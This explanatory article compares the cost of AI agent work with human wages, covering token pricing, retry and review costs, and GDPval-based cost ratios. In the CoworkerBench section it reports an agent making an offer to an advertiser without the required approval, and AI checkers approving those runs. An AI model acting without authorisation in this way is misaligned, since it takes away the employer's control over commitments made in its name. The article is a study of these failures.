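# The Cost of AI Labor Compared with Human Wages

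## What is being compared when AI work is priced against a wage?

The cost of AI labor is what it costs to have an AI system do work that an employer could otherwise pay a person to do. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text and can then write, reason and produce code. Since about 2023, developers have increasingly run them as agents. A surrounding program gives the model a task, lets it open files, run commands and look at the results, and calls it repeatedly until it submits an answer. Researchers, employers and forecasters calculate the ratio between the cost of such a run and the wage a person would have earned for the same job. Their answers differ a great deal, and much of the difference comes from what they count as the AI's cost and the person's wage, even before they consider the quality of the AI's work.

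### The price of one agent run

Building a model (training) is a separate expense from running it to produce output (inference). Developers sell inference by the token, a piece of text. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about 75 English words per 100 tokens. The API price is what a developer charges outside users per million tokens to call the model from their own software through an application programming interface (API). The developer's own cost of running the chips can be higher or lower than this price.

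Each model has several API prices. Output costs more than fresh input, which is text the model has not yet processed. Output also includes the "reasoning" tokens that a model generates before its visible answer, so even a short reply can be expensive. Cached input is the cheapest because the provider has already processed that text and can reuse the work. The cached rate matters a lot for agents because they send the whole history of the job back to the model at every step. Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, found that the median agent call at the software company JetBrains sends about 400 times as many tokens as it receives.

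The price of a run is then a sum:

cost = fresh input × input rate + cached input × cached rate + output × output rate

Some providers add a charge for writing text into the cache. *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026) tested the agent SPELL, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, on 300 bug reports from open-source software. The average attempt used 39,000 fresh input tokens, 118,000 cached ones and 14,000 output tokens. At $2.50, $0.25 and $15 per million tokens respectively, these cost about 10, 3 and 21 cents, or $0.34 in all. Output made up 8% of the tokens but over 60% of the cost.

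The table shows the cost of the same bundle of tokens at later rates, taken from OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The costs exclude cache-writing charges.

| Model | Fresh input, per million | Cached input, per million | Output, per million | Same tokens as the SPELL run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | $0.25 | $15 | $0.34 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $0.10 | $10 | $0.23 |
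| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $0.40 | $40 | $0.92 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $0.20 | $40 | $0.90 |

The last column is only an illustration, since a different model would not use the same number of tokens on the same bug. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 software problems, four times each, and found that some needed over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than others. In the runs they examined most closely, by Claude Sonnet 4.5, re-reading cached text was the largest cost, the reverse of SPELL's pattern. A single price for a run is really an average over many, because the cost varies even when the same model repeats the same problem. The most expensive of the four runs cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and in extreme cases runs on the same problem differed thirtyfold in tokens.

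### The price of a person's hour

Several wages could reasonably be used for the comparison. The broadest is the US median across all occupations, which was $24.51 an hour in May 2025 according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026), but it is a poor match for most of the work that agents do. For software developers, the Bureau's *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* gives a median of $135,980 a year, or about $65 an hour over a 2,080-hour working year. Even within this occupation, the lowest-paid tenth earned less than $82,460 (about $40 an hour) and the highest-paid tenth earned more than $214,670 (about $103 an hour).

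An employer pays the loaded wage, which is the wage plus benefits, payroll taxes and other employment costs. Private employers in the US spent an average of $46.89 per hour worked in June 2026, of which $32.82 was wages, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation Summary* (2026). Benefits make up 30% of the total and add 43% to the wage. *AlphaEval* (2026), a benchmark that prices agents' tasks at what a person would cost, multiplies US wages by 1.3, which looks a little low against these figures. With the average markup of 43%, the median developer costs about $93 an hour.

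A buyer could also hire a freelancer and pay by the job. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, compared with $0.94 and $2.39 for an agent running on two different models. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark built by OpenAI researchers, covers much bigger jobs. Its 1,400 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork had total payouts of over $1 million, an average of more than $700 each. A freelance price is a useful comparison because somebody agreed to it and the buyer owes no benefits on top.

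Expert rates are at the top end. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a mid-level Google engineer divided by 2,000 hours.

Suppose an agent does an hour's worth of a developer's work for $5. The choice of human price alone moves the result about sixfold:

| Human price for the hour | Amount | AI cost as a share of it | AI is cheaper by |
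|---|---|---|---|
| Median wage, all US occupations | $24.51 | 0.20 | 5 times |
| Median wage, software developers | $65 | 0.08 | 13 times |
| Loaded wage, software developers | $93 | 0.05 | 19 times |
| Google engineer's salary | $143.61 | 0.03 | 29 times |

An AI agent's cost should be compared with the cost of whoever would otherwise have done the job, and the choice of that person can matter more than the hourly rate. Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some repairs from their organization's own software project, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. At $65 an hour, that repair costs about $5 or $88, so a $5 agent run would roughly break even with the maintainer but be about 18 times cheaper than the contractor.

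### The cost ratio and the hour-equivalent

The cost ratio is the AI's cost divided by the human's cost for the same task. A ratio below 1 means the AI is cheaper, and a ratio of 0.05 means it costs one-twentieth as much. When tasks differ in size, it helps to compare costs per hour-equivalent. An hour-equivalent is the amount of AI work that would take a qualified person one hour, however long the AI takes. If an agent charges $6 for a job that takes a person three hours, it costs $2 per hour-equivalent, which can be compared with an hourly wage.

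An AI's cost can be compared with a wage when it is divided by the hours a person would need for the same task. Dividing by the AI's running time also gives dollars per hour, but that figure is nearly meaningless. In *Buildrix* (2026), a set of building-engineering tasks such as modeling a heat pump, agent runs took 9 minutes and cost $0.58 on average, while engineers reported 8 to 160 working hours per task. The agents cost nearly $4 per hour of running time but about 7 cents per hour-equivalent, based on the shortest human time. The second figure is the one to compare with an engineer's wage, though it deserves some suspicion because the engineers reported their own hours and 21% of the agent runs failed.

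Customers can also pay to shorten the running time. Anthropic sells a fast mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that works up to 2.5 times faster at double the token price. At full speed, the same job costs twice as much, and each hour of running time costs five times as much. Conversely, OpenAI takes 40% off some models' token rates when a job can wait up to eight hours.

The time a task takes a human only loosely predicts how many tokens an agent will use on it. Bai and colleagues found that 6.7% of the problems experts rated at under 15 minutes of work took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. A cost per hour-equivalent is therefore an average over a batch of tasks, and multiplying it by the expected length of one task can give a badly wrong estimate of that task's cost.

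### An hour of debugging

In an example from the research organization Epoch AI, a software engineer earns $50 to $100 for an hour spent debugging code. GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on tasks of about that length. At $10 per million, those tokens cost $1 to $10.

The ratio of AI cost to human cost ranges from 0.01, for the cheapest run and the best-paid engineer ($1 / $100), to 0.2, for the most expensive run and the lowest-paid engineer ($10 / $50). If the AI fixes the bug, it costs between one-hundredth and one-fifth as much as the engineer.

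The example prices every token at $10 per million, which is GPT-5's rate for output tokens. If the count includes input, this overstates the bill, because GPT-5's prices average about $1.20 per million with SPELL's mix of fresh, cached and output tokens. If the count covers only output, the bill is too low because it leaves out the input. GPT-6.2 Sol also charges $10 per million output tokens, so using it would not change the result. The same number of tokens from GPT-6.2 Astra would cost $4 to $40, which raises the worst case to 0.8.

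Kwa and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from actual runs. More than 80% of the successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have cost. They priced the expert's time at the Google engineer's rate of $143.61 an hour. A run that cost exactly a tenth of that would cost 22% of the median developer's wage for the same hours, which is still much cheaper.

### Which tasks the ratio applies to

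A cost ratio presupposes a task that the AI can finish. The usual yardstick for this is the time horizon, which Kwa and colleagues introduced at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The researchers time skilled people on a collection of tasks, mostly in software, run the AI on the same ones, and fit a curve:

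p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the AI's horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the horizon, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is σ(0), or one half. For o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, h was about 110 minutes. Horizons at 80% reliability are 4 to 6 times shorter than those at 50%.

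A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length and never on another third. The people who were timed were new to each task, which makes them more like freelancers than long-standing staff. Since May 2026, METR has warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

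### What the simple ratio leaves out

Dividing the price of a run by a wage omits several costs:

- Customers pay for failed attempts too, which is why some researchers divide the price of an attempt by its chance of success (the cost-of-pass).
- Somebody has to check the result, and the maintainers in Kwa and colleagues' study needed 3.5 minutes per submission, nearly $4 at a median developer's wage.
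- Setup takes a person's time, because the agent needs instructions and background that an employee already has.
- Tools cost extra: OpenAI charges $10 per thousand web searches, plus rent for the computers on which agents run code.
- Errors do harm after delivery, and in a simulation of mixed human and AI teams, *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), bugs that reached users were the largest cost, ahead of labor.

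Human workers also fail, and colleagues review their work. Contractors made 558 attempts at METR's longer tasks and succeeded in 286, but the official task lengths count only the successful attempts. Many of the failures came from a pay scheme that rewarded giving up early. A fair correction therefore has to add the costs of failure and review to both sides, and it won't necessarily make AI look more expensive by comparison.

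### Cheaper tasks and bigger bills

Whether a given task is cheaper with AI is a separate question from whether a firm's total AI bill is smaller than its payroll, but people often answer one with evidence about the other. The total bill depends on the quantity of AI work as well as its price, and that quantity can grow without any new hiring. If the developer who costs $93 an hour starts 20 agent runs every hour at $5 each, the agents cost $100 an hour, more than she does, even though each run may replace work worth far more than $5.

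The extra runs may not produce much. In a study of 404 engineers at JetBrains, Agarwal and colleagues found that an engineer made only about 10% more commits (saved changes to the code) in weeks when they used twice as many tokens, though much agent use went to research and planning, which a count of commits would miss. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months, but every run could still have cost less than an engineer.

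## What does a correct result cost when the AI sometimes fails?

The simplest way to count failed attempts, the cost-of-pass, follows from a short calculation about retries. Suppose each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, and the buyer tries again after every failure. The first attempt always costs c. With probability 1 − p it fails, and the buyer is back at the start with the same expected cost still to pay. If V is that expected cost, then:

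V = c + (1 − p) × V, which gives V = c / p

If an attempt costs $5 and works half the time, a correct result takes two attempts, or $10, on average. This average is called the cost-of-pass. It rises to $50 if the success rate is 10%, and it is infinite if the AI can never do the task. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, so accounting for failures matters most for long jobs.

The formula assumes that the buyer can recognize a correct result for free, that a failed attempt does no harm, and that a retry is as likely to work as the first try. These assumptions are a reasonable starting point, but they all tend to make AI look cheaper than it is.

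### Cost-of-pass with a human as fallback

In *Cost-of-Pass*, Erol, El and colleagues (2025) measured ten models from 2024 and early 2025 on six sets of questions. They ran each model eight times on up to 128 questions per set, priced the tokens at API rates, and calculated the cost-of-pass separately for each question.

The human price is a plausible hourly rate multiplied by the time a question takes, at the upper end of the range. A graduate-level science question that takes about 35 minutes at $100 an hour costs $58. The expert is assumed to always get it right. Each question goes to the model or the expert, whichever is cheaper, so the expert handles everything the model can't do.

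| Questions | Expert alone | Best single model, with the expert as fallback | Which model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | $0.02 | $0.00005 | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Grade-school math problems | $3.50 | $0.11 | o3-mini |
| Short questions about social bias | $0.10 | $0.006 | GPT-4o |
| Graduate-level science | $58 | $8.07 | o1 |
| Competition math (MATH-500) | $12 | $0.21 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Harder competition math (AIME 2024) | $20 | $2.03 | o3-mini |

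Small, cheap models were the best choice for addition, where nearly every model is almost always right. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were the best choice for difficult science and math problems, even though they cost more per attempt. On a science question, o1 cost about 25 cents and was right 74% of the time, while GPT-4o cost about one cent and was right 47% of the time.

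These models are long out of date, but the results show what makes up the cost. An attempt by o3-mini at an AIME problem cost 2 cents and succeeded 77% of the time, so division gives less than 3 cents per correct answer. The $2.03 in the table is almost entirely human labor, and is roughly the average per problem if the expert did three of the 30 problems at $20 each. Once a model is this cheap, the average cost depends mostly on how many tasks it can't do. On 16 customer-service tasks that cost $2.06 each when done by a human, the best single model only brought the average down to $1.22.

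### Two models at nearly the same price per success

In *GENESIS*, Aghayev, Elkael and colleagues (2026) did the same calculation with real bills. GENESIS is a system of agents that adds features to 5G network software and tests them. They had it build one feature five times with each of two Anthropic models.

| | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per trial | $28.36 | $17.18 |
| Success rate | 100% | 60% |
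| Cost per success | $28.36 | $28.63 |
| Time per trial | 44 minutes | 93 minutes |
| Time per success | 44 minutes | 155 minutes |

Sonnet is 39% cheaper per attempt but 27 cents more expensive per success, and each success takes 3.5 times as long. Elsewhere in the paper, Aghayev and colleagues multiply the $17.18 by 1.4 and get $24.05. That figure is too low because it assumes every retry works. Retries also fail 40% of the time, so the cost should be divided by 0.6 instead.

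Without the GENESIS system, the same models failed every trial, at a cost of $43.76 and $18.73 per run.

The near-tie is uncertain, even though the costs are given to the cent. Three successes in five trials are compatible with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%, which would put Sonnet's cost per success between $18 and $117. The costs are also medians, but the formula needs averages.

### Paying for the check

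Someone has to find out whether each attempt worked. If a check costs v, the buyer pays it on the failures as well as the successes:

cost per correct result = (c + v) / p

*HYPE-EDIT-1* (2026), a benchmark for image-editing models, uses a formula like this. For every image, it includes a cost of $0.28 for 20 seconds of a person's time at $50 an hour, and it assumes that users give up after four tries.

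For code, checking the result can easily cost more than the run. SPELL's run costs $0.34, and a maintainer's review costs $3.79. At a 50% success rate, a correct result costs $0.68 without review and $8.26 with it. If tokens were free, a correct result would still cost $7.58 with review.

Reliable models also have a greater advantage when checking is expensive. If an engineer paid $93 an hour needed ten minutes to check each GENESIS trial, each success would cost $43.86 with Opus and $54.47 with Sonnet.

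Software can do some of the checking. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026), an AI critic reviewed agents' work on a set of command-line tasks, and the agents then revised it. One round of review gave 62.7% accuracy at $0.47 per trial, and two rounds gave 65.6% at $0.61. The average cost per success rose from $0.75 to $0.93, and each additional success from the second round cost nearly $5. The second round raised one model's accuracy from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered another's from 60.7% to 58.3%.

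Other ways of spending more to improve accuracy have had similar problems. Erol and colleagues found that asking a model three or four times and taking the majority answer didn't lower the cost of a correct answer on any of their six sets. Higher accuracy can still be worth paying for. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% reliability may be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, partly because a buyer could stop checking an agent that never failed.

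### Errors that get past the check

A cost per correct result is only as useful as the buyer's ability to tell which results are correct. When Erol and colleagues had a small model pick random letters on the multiple-choice science questions, its cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best real option. Some of the guesses were right, but a buyer without the answer key couldn't tell which.

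Proper tests can be wrong too. *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation* (2026) describes a measure of electrical distortion that gave a few percent for a circuit model whose true distortion was about 41%, because it included only whole-number multiples of the base frequency. If a firm used this measure to count solved tasks, some of the results it counted as successes would be faulty.

The cost formula can include these errors. Suppose a check catches a share s of the wrong outputs and never rejects a correct one, and that each wrong output it misses does damage D. An attempt then leads to a delivered result with probability a = p + (1 − p)(1 − s), and:

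cost per delivered result = (c + v) / a + D × (1 − p)(1 − s) / a

The table applies this to an invented case in which each run costs $5, each check costs $15, the AI succeeds 80% of the time, and each missed error causes $1,000 of damage.

| Check | Running and checking | Expected damage | Total per delivered result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.00 | $200.00 | $205.00 |
| Catches three-quarters of errors | $23.53 | $58.82 | $82.35 |
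| Catches every error | $25.00 | $0 | $25.00 |

A weak check makes the AI look cheaper because it rejects fewer attempts. The visible bill is therefore lowest with no check and highest with a perfect one, even though the true cost is highest with no check and lowest with a perfect one.

Few buyers know how much damage a missed error does. In *Counting the Bandages*, independent researcher Lijo (2026) suggests calculating the break-even damage instead, which is the time saved per task divided by the extra errors per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

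Lijo applied this to an earlier experiment in which consultants did a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4. Those working without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 errors per hundred tasks, so it saved time overall only if fixing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes. That's longer than the whole task took without AI, but undoing bad advice to a client could take longer still.

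Firms are tempted to skip the check because, as the table above shows, doing so cuts the visible bill by four-fifths. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the cost of automating a task as falling steadily while the cost of verifying it rises, since verification needs scarce experts and slow feedback. In that model, firms respond by deploying unverified work. This prediction is theoretical, but the size of the saving makes it plausible.

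### Failures that repeat

The retry formula also underestimates the number of attempts when some tasks are much harder for the AI than others. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on one task and 10% on another. The first task takes 1.1 attempts on average and the second takes 10, so the average across both is about 5.6. The formula gives only two, because it uses the average success rate of 50%.

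In *CoworkerBench*, Barres, Mekala and colleagues (2026) measured how often failures repeat by running each of the benchmark's 100 tasks three times. The tasks cover 60 occupations and put an agent in an office job for a simulated day, with other AI models playing its colleagues. A run passes only if it meets every requirement, including rules about what the agent may promise or share.

The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest reasoning effort, solved 68.2% of tasks on a single run. The table covers the 94 tasks for which it has three scored runs. It compares the agent's results with those expected if each run had an independent 68.2% chance of success.

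| Result over three runs | If attempts were independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least once | 97% | 84.0% |
| Solved every time | 32% | 50.0% |
| Never solved | 3% | 16.0% |

The agent repeated its successes and failures more consistently than the formula implies. It hardly needed a retry on half the tasks, and two retries made no difference on 16% of tasks.

A sensible buyer would therefore limit the retries and then give the task to a person. Suppose each run costs $20, including the check, and a person who takes over after three failures costs $200. If the attempts were independent, the average task would cost about $35. With the failures that Barres and colleagues observed, it would cost about $62, mostly because the person would get five times as many tasks, but this is still far below the person's $200. GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional work, includes a related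 calculation in which an expert reviews each output and redoes the failures.

Trying again doesn't undo some failures. In one task, the agent acted as a television programming director who had to get the sales manager's approval before offering an advertiser a new slot. It made the offer without approval in two of three runs. In one of those runs, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already seen it. The agent solved 32 tasks on some runs but not all, and in 16 of those tasks a failing run did something the task prohibited. Such a run costs the price of another attempt plus the damage it caused.

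An AI checker would have missed most of these failures. The researchers asked five models whether the agent had handled the day well, without showing them the list of requirements. Four of them objected to only 22% to 38% of the failed runs. All five approved both runs with the unauthorized offer every time they read them.

The tasks are harder than a random sample of office work, because the researchers kept only those that at least one of four models had failed. Professionals working without AI fully passed 6.2% of their workdays, though they were new to the company and their clock ran eight times faster than real time. That figure is too low to use as a human success rate, but Erol and colleagues also make an assumption when their baseline treats the expert as always right.

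### How much checking is worth paying for

So far, each check has had a fixed price, but in practice a reviewer can spend two minutes or twenty on one. Lijo models how long a reviewer should look, adapting the theory of searching for hidden objects. The result is theoretical, and the paper tests only parts of it.

In the model, an AI's draft contains an error with probability q. If there is one, the chance of finding it within T minutes is 1 − e^(−T/κ), where κ is the average time it takes to find. Repairing an error costs R minutes, and missing it costs D minutes later on. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as it saves more than a minute of expected trouble:

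q × (D − R) / κ × e^(−T/κ) > 1

Solving for the point where the two sides are equal gives the best checking time:

T = κ × ln(q / q₀), where q₀ = κ / (D − R)

The threshold q₀ is the error rate below which checking takes more time than it saves. If finding an error takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 minutes, and dealing with one that gets through takes 10 hours, the threshold is 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%.

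| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Errors that still get through |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0.5% |

Checking time falls with the logarithm of the error rate, so cutting it from 30% to 10% saves only 5.5 minutes of checking. As the last column shows, a better AI makes the work faster but no more accurate until its error rate drops below the threshold, because the reviewer offsets the improvement by checking less.

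To be 95% confident that an AI's error rate is below the 0.85% threshold, a firm would have to pay for an audit of 352 drafts of that kind of work, and the audit would have to find no errors. A reviewer who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are spends about 12 minutes less on each task, but the missed errors turn that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes per task. This holds as long as the true error rate is above about 8.5%.

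The logarithmic rule holds only for the assumed kind of search curve. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) uses the same kind of curve in a model where workers redo faulty output themselves. The prediction that overconfident reviewers check less and miss more doesn't depend on the curve.

Lijo tested this prediction with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs with planted errors. When the error rate was 30% and the prompt gave that rate, no wrong figure got through. When the prompt gave the rate as 3%, wrong figures got through in 22.5% of the briefs, and 29 of the 40 reviews checked nothing. The gradual adjustment in the table didn't appear, since 96% of reviews in a separate test with truthful error rates checked either every figure or none. The experiment used a single AI reviewer, so it is weak evidence about how people check.

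### Choosing which results to review

Reviewers can also save time by skipping the results that are probably right, if the agent can indicate which ones those are. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this on 750 audits of patient records. Each of 16 AI systems answered a clinical question and stated its confidence. Answers below a confidence threshold went to a human reviewer, so the costs and results were:

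cost per case = agent's cost + review cost × share reviewed

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewer's success rate

The researchers set the threshold on half the cases and tested it on the other half. They required strong statistical evidence that at least 76% of final answers were right.

GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. But to meet the target, GPT-5.4 needed human review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence better predicted its mistakes. If each review costs $50, review adds an average of $19.60 per case for GPT-5.4 and $14.80 for Sonnet 5. That $4.80 difference would probably be much larger than any gap in token prices.

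No human reviewed the cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would get 90% of them right, including the hard ones that the agents were unsure about. The review shares also change in somewhat coarse steps, because some systems state only a few confidence levels and the threshold has to fall between them. Two other systems were both 66.4% accurate, but the one whose confidence was a better guide to whether it was right needed more review, 61.9% of cases against 33.9%, because its nearest workable threshold overshot the target.

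The extreme case was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was right 70.9% of the time but used only five confidence levels. It could meet the target only if a person reviewed every case, so a buyer would pay for both the agent and a full human review.

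## How much cheaper is AI on professional tasks once experts check the work?

AI can still save money when experts check every output, because reviewing work usually takes less time than producing it. The main evidence on how much of the saving remains after review comes from OpenAI's GDPval benchmark.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. These occupations, which include lawyers, accountants, nurses and film editors, are done mostly on a computer and account for a lot of pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task includes a request, often with reference files, and a human expert's finished work. The cost results come from a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation.

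Other experts in the same occupation saw the request and ranked two or more unlabeled deliverables. Each model produced three deliverables per task, and three experts graded each one. The blinding wasn't perfect, since Grok's deliverables occasionally included its name. Human graders also agreed with one another only 71% of the time, so a win partly depends on who graded it.

The researchers priced the human work by multiplying the time experts said a task takes by the median wage in that occupation. Tasks averaged 404 minutes and $361. (Elsewhere, the paper reports averages of 9.49 hours and $398 for the same 220 tasks, but its cost calculations use the lower figures.) Review averaged 109 minutes and $86, based on how long graders spent on a task the first time they saw it. Checking a deliverable costs about 24% as much as having an expert produce one.

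### From 474 times cheaper to 1.18 times

Let H be the human's cost for the task, M the cost of a model run, R the cost of reviewing the output, and w the share of outputs that are good enough to use. Patwardhan and colleagues calculate three ratios:

raw ratio = H / M

one try = H / (M + R + (1 − w) × H)

repeated tries = H / ((M + R) / w)

The raw ratio ignores quality. In the second formula, an expert reviews one output and does the whole task from scratch if it isn't good enough. In the third, the expert keeps asking for new outputs until one passes, which is the cost-of-pass with review included. All three divide the human's cost by the AI's, so they show how many times cheaper the AI is. A result below 1 means using the AI loses money.

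| Model | Share good enough | Cost of a run | Raw ratio | One try | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | $0.07 | 5,172 | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | $0.29 | 1,265 | 1.06 | 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | $0.75 | 480 | 1.13 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | $0.76 | 474 | 1.18 | 1.63 |

(The run costs are $361 divided by the raw ratio.)

One try with GPT-5 costs $307 in all: $0.76 to run the model, $86 for the review and 61% of $361 for the redos. That is 15% less than the full $361. Inference is about 0.25% of the total.

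GPT-4o has by far the largest raw ratio, but it is the only model in the table that makes tasks more expensive than having the expert do them alone. Each run costs 7 cents, but the expert's review costs $86, and the expert then has to redo seven tasks out of eight. The average task therefore costs $402 instead of $361. Running the model again adds to the cost, because each new draft needs another review and will probably fail too.

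Under these formulas, AI saves money only if w is greater than (M + R) / H, which is about 24% here. This break-even point is the same for one try and for repeated tries. Of the four models, only GPT-4o is below it.

Wages hardly affect these results because the employer pays the same expert to do the task, review the draft and redo the failures. The simple cost ratio, by contrast, could change sixfold depending on the choice of wage. If every wage doubled, GPT-5's raw ratio would double to 948, but its one-try ratio would still be 1.18. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that median wages probably understate the cost of such experienced people, but this matters only for the raw ratio.

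### Wins, ties and newer models

The paper defines w as how often graders rated the model's work better than the human's, but its figures seem to include ties. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can Already Do Some Work Tasks* reports that GPT-5 won or tied 38.8% of the time and GPT-4o 12.4%, almost exactly the figures in the cost table. Counting ties is reasonable, since a buyer should be happy with work as good as an expert's. But counting only outright wins would lower w and give a smaller saving.

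Scores have risen a lot since then. GPT-5.2 won or tied 70.9% of the time, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2*. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

The next table applies the one-try formula to these shares, with GDPval's human and review costs unchanged. It shows the result for a run at GPT-5's price and for one that costs $10.

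| Share of wins and ties | Run costs $0.76 | Run costs $10 |
|---|---|---|
| 39% (GPT-5) | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 70.9% (GPT-5.2) | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| 80% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 4.2 | 3.8 |

Raising the share from 39% to 80% nearly doubles the ratio, while making the run 13 times more expensive lowers it only from 2.3 to 2.1. At 80%, a run would have to cost about $200 before the AI stopped saving money. Halving the review time would raise the ratio from 2.3 to 3.1. To save money on this kind of work, an employer should therefore usually buy the most capable model and look for ways to check its output faster.

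A cost of $10 per run is probably high for these tasks, but plausible. Artificial Analysis (2026), an independent testing firm, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra cost $7.09 per task at maximum effort on a separate set of coding tasks. On GDPval tasks, it averaged 24 turns, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. For the cheapest models in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, which reruns the GDPval tasks, the cost per task rounds to zero.

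That leaderboard covers much newer models, but its scores can't go into the formula because it compares models with one another instead of with people. Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 1,866 points on a scale that sets DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1,600. On the usual version of this scale, that gap means Opus 5.5 would win about 82% of comparisons with DeepSeek's model. This percentage doesn't measure how often either model matches an expert, even though it looks similar to the GDPval scores above.

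### The ceiling that review sets

The bottom row of the table is close to a hard limit. If the model never failed and its runs were free, the employer would still pay for the review, so the ratio could not exceed:

H / R = 361 / 86 ≈ 4.2

When OpenAI announced GDPval, it said frontier models were roughly 100 times faster and cheaper than experts, as Lijo notes. A firm can come close to that only by skipping most expert reviews. GPT-5.5 still loses about 15% of its comparisons with experts, so the firm would deliver a fair amount of work that an expert would have done better.

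Skipping the review may already make sense for some narrower jobs. In one of Lijo's experiments, a small model, Claude Haiku 5.5, drafted 140 short financial briefs without an error. An AI reviewer checked every line of 20 of the drafts and found nothing to correct. Drafting and review together cost 2.2 times as much as having a stronger model write the brief alone. But a sample of 140 clean drafts supports only 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 2.1%.

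### If a rejected draft doesn't need a full redo

The one-try formula assumes that when a draft isn't good enough, the expert throws it away and starts again. This is often too pessimistic. Lijo works out how much depends on it by letting the cost of fixing a rejected draft range from nothing to a full redo. GPT-5's runs take about 4.5 minutes, so the time saving lies between

404 / (4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404) = 1.12

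and

404 / (4.5 + 109) = 3.56

The table adds a case halfway between the two, and applies the same calculation to costs.

| What it takes to fix a rejected draft | Times faster | Times cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| A full redo | 1.12 | 1.18 |
| Half a redo | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Nothing | 3.56 | 4.2 |

Patwardhan and colleagues' estimate is therefore at the bottom of the range. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting, which gives some reason to think the true figure is higher. For example, over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, which a better prompt eliminated. Prompting also raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. An increase from 39% to 44% would raise the one-try ratio from 1.18 to 1.25, whereas making inference free would leave it at 1.18.

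Another group of experts rated how bad GPT-5's losing deliverables were. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic. They judged another 23% to be better than the human's work, and most of the rest to be acceptable but weaker. If a firm redoes only the bad and catastrophic work, it redoes about 18% of tasks instead of 61%, the average cost falls to about $151, and GPT-5 is 2.4 times cheaper than the expert. The firm would save as much by replacing GPT-5 with a model that wins or ties over 80% of the time, but here it gets somewhat worse work.

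About 3% of the losing deliverables, or nearly 2% of everything GPT-5 produced, were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. If review catches all of these and nothing else, it still pays for itself when the average catastrophic error would cause more than about $4,700 of damage. All three ratios exclude this damage and are calculated as if the reviewer never misses anything.

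### Other biases in the estimate

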